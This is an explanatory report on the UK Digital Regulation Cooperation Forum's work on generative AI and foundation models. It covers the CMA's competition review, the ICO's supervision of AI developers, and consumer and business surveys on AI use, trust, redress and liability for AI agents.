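# The UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's work on generative AI and foundation models

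## The forum, its members and their separate work on foundation models

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators whose responsibilities overlap online. They take part voluntarily, and the forum has no legal powers of its own. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms and markets. Ofcom regulates broadcasting and telecoms and enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The fourth member is the data protection regulator, which was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until 30 September 2026 and is now the Information Commission. DRCF publications still call it the ICO.

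Since mid-2023 the four regulators have used the forum to study generative AI, meaning machine learning models that produce new text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt. Many generative AI tools run on foundation models. These large models are trained on broad data, and other firms can adapt them to many uses.

The forum exists because one online service can fall under several sets of rules. *DRCF* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer on the news site PPC Land, gives the example of a consent banner on a news website. The banner is a data protection matter for the ICO. It also concerns the CMA if a dominant platform designs it to steer users' data towards itself and away from rivals. Scam advertisements on the same page concern Ofcom, and also the FCA if they promote unregulated investments.

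### How the forum works

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched the DRCF on 1 July 2020. In the launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, they argued that online platforms made it necessary for them to cooperate more closely than they already did. The FCA, until then an observer, became a full member in April 2021.

The DRCF has a small core team, which its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) puts at 16 people. By May 2026 the Institute for Government, a think tank whose figures Rijo cites, counted about 20 full-time staff, some on secondment from the member regulators and others employed through Ofcom. The members share the cost equally, and their chief executives take turns as chair. Each autumn the forum asks businesses, academics and civil society where the regulators' rules overlap or conflict, and each spring it publishes a workplan.

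The DRCF makes no rules, takes no enforcement decisions and cannot direct its members. Stephen Almond, then the ICO's director of technology and innovation, told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that even when the regulators decide something together, each makes and answers for its own decision. He said the group has no process for overruling a member.

### The argument over statutory powers

In March 2019, before the DRCF existed, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed a "Digital Authority" with the power to instruct regulators. It returned to the idea in December 2021. In *Digital regulation* (2021), the committee welcomed the DRCF as "a small step in the right direction" but doubted that voluntary cooperation would be enough.

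Some of its doubts were about the forum's permanence, since witnesses pointed out that the members could dissolve it at little notice. The more serious worry was that two regulators may want opposite things from the same technology. Encryption, for instance, protects users' privacy but can make it harder to protect children. Companies might then play one regulator off against another. Elena Abrusci, an academic witness, warned that without an independent chair the more powerful members could dominate. Andrew Murray of the London School of Economics objected that the forum included children's rights in its workplan but did not have the Children's Commissioner as a member.

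The committee recommended that Parliament put the forum on a statutory footing as a "Digital Regulation Board", with an independent chair answerable to Parliament and the power to resolve conflicts by directing members. It also wanted the regulators to be legally required to consult and cooperate with each other.

The government rejected the board in March 2022. According to the House of Lords Library, it argued that a body able to direct regulators might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability", and that the government and the legislature, not a coordinating board, should manage trade-offs between regulators. The second reason has some force, because a board that ranked privacy against child safety would be making policy. But Almond had also told the committee that legislation takes years to change while new products can take weeks, so leaving every trade-off to Parliament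 means that some will go unsettled for a long time.

The DRCF told the committee that a new authority would create more coordination work and duplicate scarce staff. But its three founders had acknowledged in April 2021 that a voluntary approach had limits, and had suggested duties to consult and cooperate. The government accepted that statutory measures might sometimes be necessary and pointed to planned provisions in the Online Safety Bill to help Ofcom and the ICO work together. The forum remains non-statutory.

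Mira Murati, then a senior vice-president at OpenAI, told the committee's inquiry that there was a "huge void in regulation" of AI. Less than two years later, the DRCF took a very different view.

### The forum's first position on generative AI

In June 2023, policy, technical and economic staff from the four regulators held a workshop on generative AI. On 19 July, the DRCF published an article on the workshop's main themes, *Maximising the benefits of Generative AI for the digital economy* (2023). The regulators thought many of the risks resembled those of older and simpler AI, but more powerful tools could make them more severe.

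Ofcom was watching for synthetic child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, and considering the quality of news and the security of telecoms networks. The ICO had set out data protection questions for developers to consider. The CMA was examining whether the market for foundation models was competitive enough, and the FCA was looking at consumer protection, competition, market integrity, governance and operational resilience in finance.

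The benefits also differed by field. Telecoms companies were already using generative AI to manage power distribution, spot network outages and detect fraud. Financial firms could use it to create synthetic data for training models that identify financial crime. The regulators also saw possible uses in their own offices.

The DRCF's main legal claim was that generative AI is already regulated in the UK, and it called the opposite belief a "common misconception". Data protection law applies to generative AI whenever a developer or user processes personal data. Consumer protection rules forbid firms from giving consumers false or misleading information, whether a person or a model wrote it. Banks must meet operational resilience requirements whatever technology they use.

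These examples support the DRCF's claim that existing law covers many of the risks, but they do not show that it covers all of them. In July 2023, Ofcom was still only the "incoming" online safety regulator for synthetic abuse and terrorist material, which are among the gravest risks on the list.

The DRCF also wanted to hear from people other than the large technology firms that had dominated the debate. It cited a short Ofcom survey of UK internet users in which 58 percent agreed that they were worried about generative AI's future impact on society and 9 percent disagreed. It then proposed seven questions for joint analysis:

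1. How is the technology likely to change in the coming months, and what new capabilities will it bring?
2. How do consumers and citizens use generative AI in their daily lives, and how does this vary between demographic groups?
3. How do regulated services use it, and do they get it from open-source or proprietary systems?
4. How well do those services understand the way existing regulation applies to generative AI, and where could this be clearer?
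5. How should the regulators work with the government on any gaps in regulation, in line with its AI White Paper of March 2023?
6. How could the way they regulate generative AI affect competition, innovation, consumer wellbeing and people's rights and freedoms?
7. How can regulators and other public bodies use generative AI in their own operations to improve the experience of consumers and industry?

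Most of these are requests for information, which the DRCF can gather even though it has no powers. Gaps in regulation are harder for it to address, because it can identify them but cannot fill them.

### The CMA's review of foundation models

By the time of the workshop, the CMA had begun the largest piece of work on the subject that the 2023 article mentions. It opened its review on 4 May 2023, after the government's AI White Paper. The CMA's launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), described the speed at which AI models were spreading as "unrivalled in economic history" and argued that open markets and consumer protection would be necessary to sustain the innovation. The CMA wanted to know how these markets might evolve, how that would affect competition and consumers, and which principles should guide the markets. It told Parliament that between 15 and 20 people contributed, equivalent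 to roughly ten full-time staff over four months. That is a large commitment compared with the DRCF's core team of 16, which covered every digital topic.

The CMA published its first report on 18 September 2023, after consulting more than 70 organisations and experts. In *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, it summarised its fears as false information and AI-enabled fraud in the short term and, in the longer term, a handful of firms with entrenched market power charging high prices or offering worse products. The CMA left copyright, online safety, data protection and security out of scope. Two of these subjects belong to other DRCF members, so the review could not have replaced a joint one.

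The CMA proposed seven principles and, after further consultation, settled on six in April 2024. The table compares the two versions, using the summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood and the CMA's own explanations.

| Principle | September 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ready access to key inputs without unnecessary restrictions | Largely the same |
| Diversity | A lasting variety of business models, open and closed | Extended to types of model |
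| Choice | Enough choice for businesses in how they use models | Extended to consumers; now includes switching |
| Flexibility | Freedom to switch models or use several | No longer a separate principle |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive bundling, tying or self-preferencing | Also no use of partnerships to shield firms from competition |
| Transparency | Information for businesses and consumers on risks and limitations | Developers must also give deployers enough information |
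| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for outputs to consumers | Each firm takes responsibility for what it controls |

The change to accountability matters most for consumers. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) starts from what each firm knows and controls. A firm that builds a model and puts it in its own product controls the whole chain. If another business uses the model through the developer's interface, the developer knows how it trained the model, while the business knows what data it added and what it uses the result for. The original developer of an open-source model has little control once others modify it. The CMA therefore tied responsibility to control and asked developers to pass on the information that deployers need. This is more realistic than saying that everyone is accountable, although a consumer who gets a bad answer from a chatbot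 may find it harder to work out who is to blame. The CMA stressed that firms throughout the chain already have obligations under consumer law.

The CMA had grown more concerned about the market by 11 April 2024, when it published remarks by its chief executive, Sarah Cardell: "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a short update paper from the same day, identifies three connected risks.

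The first risk is that a firm controlling the computing power, data and expertise needed to build a capable model could withhold them from challengers. It might do so to protect its own model or an older business, such as search, that a rival's model could threaten.

A second risk arises at the other end of the chain, where models reach users. Firms that already supply popular search engines, phones or office software can build in their own model, or a partner's, and make alternatives harder to choose. Microsoft, for example, had put its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and Bing. If such a product also generates useful data, the firm can use that data to improve its model, which strengthens the product further.

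The CMA's third concern was partnerships. It counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia. It accepted that independent developers may need such deals to survive. But it suspected that large firms could use them to neutralise competitors, and that some firms may have structured deals to avoid merger control.

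The CMA's underlying argument is that the same few companies can shape these markets and have a reason to, since AI could disrupt the businesses they dominate. Its evidence that they can was fairly strong, but its evidence of harm was weaker, and it wrote almost entirely about what firms "could" or "may" do. It also reported signs of lively competition. Developers had released more than 120 foundation models between September 2023 and March 2024, of which 52 were open-source, and new suppliers of AI chips were appearing. A competition authority that waits for proof of harm may act only after a market has tipped to one or two firms, and Cardell said the CMA meant to apply the lessons of earlier digital markets.

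The principles are not binding; the CMA "urged" firms to follow them and relied on its other powers to compel them. In April 2024 it was examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the effect of foundation models on cloud computing, and it planned a paper on AI chips. In July it joined the European Commission and two US agencies in a statement on competition in generative AI. The statement echoed the CMA's own findings, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024). Since January 2025 the CMA has also had new powers over the most powerful digital firms under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. By April 2025 it was investigating search and mobile ecosystems, which the update paper had listed as important routes by which models reach users.

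The review seems to have faded as a distinct project, though. The CMA had promised another update for autumn 2024, but in September 2025 the latest entry on its case page, *AI Foundation Models*, was still the April 2024 technical report.

### The ICO, Ofcom and the FCA

The ICO consulted on generative AI in 2024 and then began supervising developers directly. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO selected 11 companies in 2025 based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, Stability AI and DeepSeek had made changes or promised to. The changes include clearer information about how the companies use people's data, better ways for people to exercise their rights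 and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into xAI's Grok chatbot, which was still under way in October.

The figure of ten includes both completed changes and commitments, and the ICO is still monitoring whether the companies keep those commitments. The DRCF was right in 2023 that UK data protection law applied to generative AI, but three years later the ICO, the regulator responsible for that law, said that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply. It has raised the problem with the government.

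The Online Safety Act gave legal backing to Ofcom's concern with harmful AI-generated content by giving the regulator duties over search services and services where users share content. The other regulators also use Ofcom's figures. The CMA's update paper, for instance, relied on 2023 Ofcom research, which found that 31 percent of UK adults and 79 percent of 13 to 17-year-olds had used a generative AI tool.

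The FCA started from its existing rules. It published a discussion paper on AI in 2022 and was still analysing the responses when the DRCF article appeared. According to the article, regulated firms must meet the same standards whether or not they use AI. Firms therefore have no separate AI rulebook to follow, but they have to work out how the existing rules apply to AI.

### Which work was joint

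Individual regulators, not the forum, did all of the work described above. The DRCF's 2023 article only reported on the CMA's review, Ofcom's monitoring and the FCA's discussion paper. The ICO supervised developers under its own powers.

The joint work is smaller and consists mostly of research and events. The DRCF's project page, *AI Regulation* (2023), lists research on how consumers use generative AI and how organisations adopt it, a workshop with firms that deploy it, and studies of the market for auditing algorithms. The DRCF also ran workshops on fairness and transparency and invited outside bodies such as the Bank of England and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. It estimates that sharing its AI research in 2024/25 probably saved each regulator £200,000.

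The members' separate and joint work overlap in a few places. The CMA's update paper of April 2024 announced two projects with other members: the DRCF's consumer research, and a statement with the ICO on how competition, consumer and data protection law interact in foundation models. The statement appeared as a joint article in March 2025.

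## What the consumer research found

One question the DRCF set itself in 2023 was how people use generative AI in their daily lives. It has since published two studies by the consultancy Thinks Insight & Strategy, one based on conversations with 45 people and the other on a survey of 4,000. In November 2026 it added a paper that also covers agentic AI, which refers to systems that plan and act towards a goal.

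### How people decide whether to trust an AI tool

The FCA and the CMA commissioned the first study, Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI*, and the DRCF published it on 9 July 2024. The researchers reviewed existing evidence and then worked with 45 people through an online community, focus groups and interviews. Some participants already used generative AI, while others tried it for the first time during the research. They discussed three hypothetical cases in which someone asked an AI tool for financial or debt advice. The study can show how people reason, but its sample is too small to estimate how common their views are.

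Participants knew the term "generative AI" but used it interchangeably with "AI". They typically began by playing with a tool at home and then used it for small tasks at work. A few went on to ask it for mental health support. All participants described AI as one step in a longer process and claimed to check its answers, but these checks ranged from a quick web search to a conversation with an expert.

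Participants often could not tell whether financial advice was right, so they relied on cues. They trusted a tool more if it came from a well-known firm, required little personal data and did a task that resembled something familiar, such as listing mortgage rates as a price comparison site does. They also trusted it more if it listed its sources and if a human had reviewed the answer or was available to discuss it.

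None of these cues guarantees good advice. Participants found a tool more transparent when it gave sources, even if they did not check them, and a firm can put links and a famous logo on a poor product. Thinks Insight & Strategy also warned that the preference for known brands could lock new firms out of the market. The CMA has a similar concern about companies that already control the products people use.

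Most participants had never considered whether anyone regulates generative AI. They knew finance is heavily regulated and assumed AI financial advice must be too. "I bet this sort of thing would fall under the FCA," one woman said. They expected the organisation offering the tool, not its developer, to put mistakes right, and some thought the organisation would refund their losses.

The researchers also tested notices, and people trusted the tool more when a notice said that regulation was in place. When a notice said that they were responsible for their own decisions, they paused and felt a greater need to check the answer. These were reactions in a research session, and people may pay less attention to a warning they see every day.

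### Who uses generative AI, and who knows it

The second study, Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025), surveyed 4,000 adults between 13 and 24 January 2025. The DRCF published the results on 11 April. Respondents came from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, social grade and employment. The survey therefore leaves out people who are not online, and because it did not select people at random, its respondents may differ from other internet users in ways it does not capture.

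Some 92 percent of respondents had heard of generative AI, but only 10 percent thought they could explain it in detail and another 42 percent in part. Asked to pick a definition from a list, 71 percent chose the right one. The researchers call the difference a "confidence gap" and suggest that people understand more than they think. That seems generous, because the researchers had made the wrong answers, such as AI that can operate heavy machinery, easier to spot after a trial run.

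The figures for use depend on what counts as use:

- 35 percent said they had used a generative AI tool when asked directly.
- 15 percent said they had not, or were unsure, but then picked out a tool they had used from a list of names such as ChatGPT.
- 25 percent had not used any tool on the list but had seen AI summaries in Google or Bing results.

The survey report combines the last two groups into the 40 percent who had used generative AI without realising it, which it calls "unconscious use". This label is too broad, because it would include any respondent who said they had seen a search summary and knew it was generative AI, but had not earlier claimed to use a tool. Seeing a summary is also a weak form of use. The researchers left the search-only group out when they asked "users" about their experiences, so in those results "users" means the other 50 percent.

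The DRCF's recap of a March 2025 event gives another figure: 70 percent of adults "claim to have used GenAI". This may come from other research, because it matches no figure in the survey. When asked directly, 35 percent of respondents said they had used generative AI. Adding those who recognised a tool raises the total to 50 percent, and adding those who had seen search summaries raises it to 75 percent, but neither group had claimed to use generative AI.

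### Five groups of consumers

Overall, 53 percent of respondents thought the benefits and risks of generative AI were equal, 25 percent saw more risks and 22 percent saw more benefits. The researchers divided respondents into five segments using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers.

| Segment | Share of consumers | Have used generative AI or seen it in search | Most common view | Confident that the UK regulates it well |
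|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident Embracers | 18% | 95% | More benefits than risks (56%) | 76% |
| Cautious Adopters | 22% | 86% | Equal (64%) | 44% |
| Wary Triallists | 31% | 78% | Equal (65%) | 15% |
| Uncertain Onlookers | 11% | 49% | Equal (60%) | 11% |
| Sceptical Rejectors | 18% | 56% | More risks than benefits (69%) | 1% |

The researchers formed the groups using answers that included confidence in regulation and trust in what AI tools produce, so the differences in the final column partly reflect how the groups were defined.

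Cautious Adopters trusted AI much less than Confident Embracers did, but were about as likely to have used it for riskier purposes. In their personal lives, 28 percent of Cautious Adopters mostly or completely trusted AI outputs, compared with 86 percent of Confident Embracers. Sixteen percent of Cautious Adopters and 17 percent of Confident Embracers had used AI for financial decisions, and 9 percent of each group had used it for mental health support.

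### How many people reported harm

The survey report's summary says a third of users had noticed problems and one in ten of those reported harm. That would be about 3% of users, but the detailed results suggest a higher figure.

The researchers asked about harm only among the 1,433 of 2,037 users (70 percent) who had experienced at least one of ten listed problems, such as inaccurate information, missing context or hidden advertising. Of these, 11 percent, or about 158 people, said that a problem had harmed them or someone else. That is nearly 8 percent of all users surveyed. The summary's "third" appears to come from a sentence in the main text which says that 70 percent of users had not noticed any problem, but the chart beside it shows that only 24 percent chose "none of these".

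Even the corrected figure is imprecise, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as harm. The report's examples include scams and mistakes at work, but also students getting caught using AI in exams where it was banned. The survey also didn't compare AI with other sources, so it can't show whether people would have done better with a web search.

Among people who had experienced problems, Cautious Adopters reported harm about as often as Confident Embracers (17 and 16 percent). The figure for men aged 18 to 34 was 18 percent. Thinks Insight & Strategy concluded that unconscious users face a higher risk, since people cannot take precautions with a tool they do not know they are using. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it on the largest part of that group, people who had only seen search summaries, because it did not ask them about harm.

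Many people who knew they were using AI took few precautions. About a fifth of users had tried none of the checks listed in the survey. The most common check, used by 26 percent, was to question the AI further or rephrase the prompt, which still relies on the same source.

Far more people wanted something put right than reported harm. Six percent of users had sought redress, 12 percent had needed it but did not know how to get it, and 10 percent had needed it but thought it was impossible. The question's definition of redress included an apology or a change to the tool, so some of these cases were probably complaints about poor answers rather than serious losses.

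### Regulation, compensation and search summaries

When the researchers asked which bodies regulate generative AI in the UK, 32 percent of respondents said that there was no regulation. The DRCF had called this belief a "common misconception" in 2023. Among the named bodies, respondents most often picked the National Cyber Security Centre, at 25 percent, although it is not a regulator. Only 24 percent picked any of the DRCF's four members. Eleven percent picked the ICO, the highest share of the four, and 4 percent picked the CMA, which had spent a year reviewing foundation models.

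Among respondents, 29 percent were confident that the UK regulates generative AI well, and 38 percent were not. Fewer (22 percent) were confident that someone could seek compensation if something went wrong, and 44 percent were not.

Each respondent also answered questions on one of three topics, so each set of answers comes from about 1,330 people. One group imagined that an AI tool had miscalculated someone's tax and that the person had to pay a penalty. Of this group, 41 percent expected no compensation, although 27 percent thought the tax authority would waive the penalty because AI had caused the error. Another group considered an investment that lost money after an AI tool recommended it, and 53 percent expected no compensation.

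These answers seem to contradict the 2024 study, in which people assumed they could get their money back. This may be because people expect protection from their bank that they do not expect from a chatbot. Participants in 2024 were thinking about tools that banks and other organisations offered to their customers, while the survey's scenarios mentioned only "a generative AI tool".

The third group answered questions about AI search summaries. Only 14 percent never read them, and 70 percent found them helpful. More people would consider using them for low-stakes questions such as recipes (53 percent) than for financial information (19 percent). Among those who did not always read them, 33 percent said they did not know whether they could trust the summaries, and 11 percent had noticed errors. The researchers infer that people doubt the summaries partly because they cannot tell when one is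 wrong.

### AI and personal finance in 2026

The FCA commissioned newer evidence for the Mills Review, its study of how AI will affect retail financial services in the long term. *AI Consumer Research* (2026), by the research firm Yonder, surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts in April 2026 and found that 16 percent used AI for at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension.

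Use has probably grown since January 2025, but the two surveys cannot show by how much. In the 2025 survey, 10 percent said they had used generative AI for a calculation like the pension tax example, and 11 percent had used it to research investments. Yet only about 5 percent of the whole sample ticked "financial decisions" in the same survey's list of personal uses. If question wording can double the answer within one survey, a rise from 10 or 11 percent to 16 percent between two surveys is weak evidence of how much use has grown. Yonder also asked about AI in general and covered a wider range of tasks.

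Yonder found that 72 percent of people who used AI for personal finance had it summarise or explain information, and 61 percent asked it what they should do. About a quarter uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements, and 14 percent gave it continuing access to their data, accounts or software. Participants in the 2024 research had treated requests for too much personal data as a warning sign. Most people still checked the advice, as the 2024 participants had said they did. For each of the six product types Yonder reports on, 62 to 80 percent of those who had used AI compared its advice with other information.

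Yonder also described AI services with three levels of independence and asked people whether they would use them. For a tool that only makes recommendations, 36 percent said they definitely or probably would. This fell to 30 percent if the AI could act with permission each time, and to 20 percent if it acted alone within limits the person had set. Respondents saw the versions in that order, which may have encouraged them to rate each one lower than the last. Still, one in five would consider handing over some financial decisions, which the 2024 participants had generally not wanted to do.

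The most worrying result was that some people wrongly expected redress for bad AI advice. Yonder asked what people could do if they took investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT and something went wrong. There is no formal route to redress, and 40 percent knew this. Another 21 percent wrongly believed that they had a right to complain or could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Among people who already used AI for their finances, the group most exposed to bad advice, 41 percent held this mistaken belief, about twice the share of the public.

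### The November 2026 paper

The DRCF raised these issues with politicians in June 2026 at a breakfast it hosted in Parliament with the all-party group on AI. According to the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026), the speakers agreed that AI will succeed only if consumers trust it. Karen Croxson of the CMA said that people must be able to trust AI assistants to act in their interests, and that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do. William Malcolm of the ICO warned against a "rush to market".

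Yonder's consumer research compared regular AI users who did and did not trust AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them. Among those who did, 39 percent thought they could complain if AI advice went wrong, compared with 18 percent of those who did not. More trust will increase adoption, but it will protect consumers only if the tools are trustworthy.

In the same month, the DRCF asked for evidence on how consumers view the risks of generative and agentic AI in its two-part *Call for Input* (2026). The first part, due by 3 July, covered consumers' attitudes, including which risks they would accept to save money or time. The second, due by 2 September, covered ways to protect them.

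The DRCF invited industry, academics, civil society and consumers to respond. The technology trade association CCIA (2026), many of whose members develop generative and agentic AI, offered to share evidence on how consumers use these services. In its response to the second part, it listed safeguards that firms can adopt, such as testing by outside experts, automated guardrails and rules that halt deployment when a model fails an evaluation. Such responses can be well informed, but they come from organisations with their own interests and cannot show how common a view is among consumers.

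The DRCF published the resulting paper on 12 November, two weeks after its members' joint statement on AI agents that act for consumers. The paper draws on the responses and wider research, and identifies quality, transparency, and human oversight and control among the things that make AI trustworthy to consumers. It also covers accountability, safeguards and routes to redress.

Giving users control over an AI agent is difficult. In its call for input, the DRCF suggested settings such as "approve before action", and Yonder's figures indicate that more people would use an agent that asks first. But the DRCF also acknowledged that consumers may lack the interest and understanding that repeated consent requests assume. If an agent asks permission for every small step, users could get used to clicking "yes" without reading, but asking less often leaves more room for expensive mistakes.

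That makes redress more important, and the DRCF asked whether regulators should mandate strict liability, under which a firm must pay for harm even if it was not at fault. In Yonder's survey, 32 percent said they would use AI more in personal finance if there were clear rules protecting people when something went wrong, the most common condition chosen.

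## What firms reported and what the regulators learned from using AI

Businesses that use generative AI want to know who is responsible when it goes wrong, since most depend on a model that another company built. The DRCF has asked them about this at workshops and public events, through an advice service and in a survey. Nearly all of this evidence is firms' own accounts of what they do. The regulators have likewise described their own use of AI but reported few measurements.

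### The 2024 workshop and the two forums

In January 2024, the DRCF held a virtual workshop with 21 firms that were deploying generative AI in fields such as telecoms, broadcasting, cybersecurity and mental health services. According to findings the DRCF (2024) published that May, the firms had deliberately started with uses they considered low-risk. These included writing job descriptions, telling customers about new deals through chatbots, and classifying malicious content with language models. Many firms tried a model in one part of the business before extending it to the rest.

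The firms said they could not develop their own foundation models, partly because of the cost of computing power. Instead, they bought finished products, used a developer's model through its interface or adapted an open-source model. They spread their purchases across several vendors to avoid depending on one. Many hoped to use more open models, because adapting one takes far less computing power than training from scratch and gives a firm more control over testing.

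Buying a model makes compliance harder, because the buyer is responsible for a system whose training data it may never have seen. The firms strongly supported guidance on what developers and adopters should disclose about training data, risk assessments and model performance. Three months later, the CMA added a similar point to its non-binding principles, but the DRCF's next step was only an internal workshop on transparency.

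The firms also said that they checked products against the rules and tried to provoke harmful outputs before launch. Afterwards, they monitored complaints and kept in touch with the vendor. The DRCF had heard about many of the same steps in 2022, at workshops on buying AI systems, and inferred that existing safeguards also suit generative AI. But it did not test how well the safeguards work, and firms willing to discuss their AI with four regulators are probably more careful than most.

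In March 2025, about 200 people attended the DRCF's Responsible Generative AI Forum. The DRCF reported that Brhmie Balaram of the NHS AI Lab described tools that transcribe GP consultations so doctors can concentrate on their patients. Michael Veale, an academic who studies digital rights, explained how hard it is for users to work out who is responsible when several companies contribute to an AI system.

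By the second forum, on 10 March 2026, AI agents had complicated that problem. Panellists discussed how hard it is for companies to keep full control of the AI they deploy (DRCF, 2026). They also pointed out that AI can harm people who never used it, whom consumer protection may not cover. A law firm's account on the legal news site Mondaq compared UK AI regulation to a road sign saying that another sign is not in use. Businesses still did not know how liability for an agent's mistakes would be decided.

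### The AI and Digital Hub

For a year from April 2024, firms could get free, informal and non-binding advice about their own products from the DRCF's AI and Digital Hub. To qualify, a product had to be innovative, use AI or digital technology, benefit the public and fall under at least two of the four regulators. One start-up asked how its age checks could meet both online safety and data protection rules. A single regulator led each response, but every regulator involved had to approve it.

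The Hub received 30 applications, according to the DRCF's review of the pilot, *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). Nine applicants received full responses and 11 received partial help. The other 10 did not meet the criteria or dropped out for reasons such as losing touch with the Hub. Most applicants were small or micro businesses, and some did not know enough about the rules to know what to ask.

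The DRCF aimed to respond within eight weeks but took between 93 and 169 days, so even the fastest response was more than five weeks late. The review attributes the delays partly to the regulators' different approval procedures, guidance still in development and the time it took to refine applicants' questions.

The pilot cost £1.27 million, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 firms it helped. That includes £256,000 for setting up the Hub, so a permanent service would probably cost less per firm. Computer Weekly's *Multi-agency pilot aims to help innovators navigate regulatory landscape* reported government backing of more than £2 million. The DRCF also published eight anonymised case studies that other firms can use. Demand was low for a free service, even though a marketing campaign was shown 3.1 million times on LinkedIn.

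The DRCF commissioned an independent evaluation from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES). Firms told the evaluators that they understood the rules better, felt more confident and had saved time and money. One had made the UK a priority market after receiving advice. These are the impressions of firms that received free help, and the evaluation does not compare those firms with similar ones that received none.

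In *Regulation isn't a roadblock* (2025), Kate Jones, the DRCF's chief executive, wrote that the Hub had helped 20 businesses launch their products "quickly, responsibly, and confidently". But 11 of the 20 received only partial help, and Jones noted that most were still at the idea or early development stage.

The regulators seem to have gained at least as much as the firms. They had to agree on wording despite differing on how much risk to take, and they became more willing to show each other early drafts. According to the review, their responses were not yet fully cohesive. CSES recommended continuing the Hub on a modestly larger scale, with more time for complex questions and new services such as "regulatory sprints" alongside the advice.

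### What firms said about AI agents

The DRCF turned from individual products to shared topics. On 10 October 2025, the day it published the review, it launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, with agentic AI as the first theme. The DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025), open until 6 November, put six questions to businesses, academics and civil society, including where the rules were unclear and what support would help. The DRCF said it did not plan to give advice or guidance in reply. It also held a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. This format can reach more firms than the pilot did, but it offers less to a firm with a specific legal problem.

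The DRCF drew on the responses in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper that does not set policy. On 10 April 2026, the DRCF (2026) separately published the main points firms had raised.

On liability, firms said that responsibility is split between parties when another company's agent works inside their systems. They suggested tiers of accountability and a clear "issuer of record", which appears to mean a named party that answers for the agent. They also proposed "know your agent" checks, a name that echoes banks' "know your customer" checks, and switches that shut an agent down when something goes wrong. These measures would make it easier to trace mistakes and limit the damage, but someone would still have to decide who pays for it.

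Consent is difficult because an agent keeps working after the user's first instruction, and what the user still wants can become unclear. Firms suggested that permission should expire when the task ends, so an agent looking for a mortgage would lose its authority once the user had a mortgage. They also suggested prominent requests to renew consent. Expiry avoids the drawbacks of repeated requests, but it doesn't suit ongoing tasks such as managing household bills.

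Firms accepted that data protection law applies whatever the technology, but said the UK GDPR, the main such law, takes a lot of time to navigate. Start-ups and sole traders especially wanted guidance. Firms also worried that AI agents act faster than people can review their actions, and suggested releasing new capabilities in stages and monitoring them in real time.

Stakeholders preferred duties that depend on how much autonomy a system has and where a firm uses it, rather than a division of systems into "agentic" and "not agentic". An agent handling someone's money would then face stricter rules than a general office tool. Sarah Meyers, the DRCF's head of innovation and governance, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that stakeholders favoured building on existing law over new legislation for agents. They did want more clarity about how the rules apply.

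Businesses have an interest in avoiding new legislation. Lorna McGregor, a law professor at the University of Essex, told IAPP that many civil society groups lack trust because they see little enforcement, so regulators who rely on existing law must also use it effectively. The DRCF had invited civil society to respond to its call, but its April summary covers what firms said and does not show how many respondents held each view. The DRCF returned to accountability in its June 2026 call for input, where it asked whether consumers expect the provider, the developer or the user to answer for harm.

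### The 2026 business survey

The workshop and roundtables could not show how common any practice was. The DRCF's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026), an article published on 9 April, drew on a survey of UK businesses and on interviews with senior people in government, regulators, AI suppliers and firms that use AI. It gives three main figures:

- About 29 percent of firms said that the technical skills to build or adapt AI systems were a main hurdle.
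- About 53 percent said they tell users when they are dealing with AI, what its limits are and how to report problems.
- 88 percent said they use formal standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

The article calls the survey "large-scale" but does not give the sample size or explain how the DRCF chose the firms. It states that the findings do not represent the views of the member regulators.

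A government survey from the previous year casts doubt on the last figure as a description of UK business. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), drew on 3,500 telephone interviews with businesses that had at least five staff. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and the results were weighted by business size and sector. Only 16 percent of businesses used AI, and another 5 percent planned to. Among those with 250 or more staff, 36 percent used it.

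Only 9 percent of the businesses called for the DSIT survey took part, and the person in charge of technology may not know which tools staff use without permission. AI use has probably grown since the survey. Even so, a firm that does not use AI has little reason to adopt a standard for managing it, so the 88 percent figure cannot apply to businesses in general.

It may not apply to AI users in general either. DSIT's researchers held follow-up interviews with 100 businesses, both users and non-users of AI, and very few had any internal policy on using AI responsibly. The interviews cannot provide a reliable percentage, but they contrast sharply with the DRCF's survey. The DRCF may have surveyed unusually large or well-organised firms, or its respondents may have interpreted "using" a standard loosely.

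The skills figure may be too low for a different reason. In the DSIT survey, 54 percent of businesses that used AI said that limited skills, expertise or knowledge had held back wider use, nearly twice the DRCF's 29 percent. The DRCF figure concerns skills for building or adapting systems, and most firms do neither. Among businesses in the DSIT survey that used language tools, 71 percent had bought them ready-made and 14 percent had developed or adapted them in-house. The DRCF figure could therefore miss firms that buy a chatbot but lack the skills to judge its answers.

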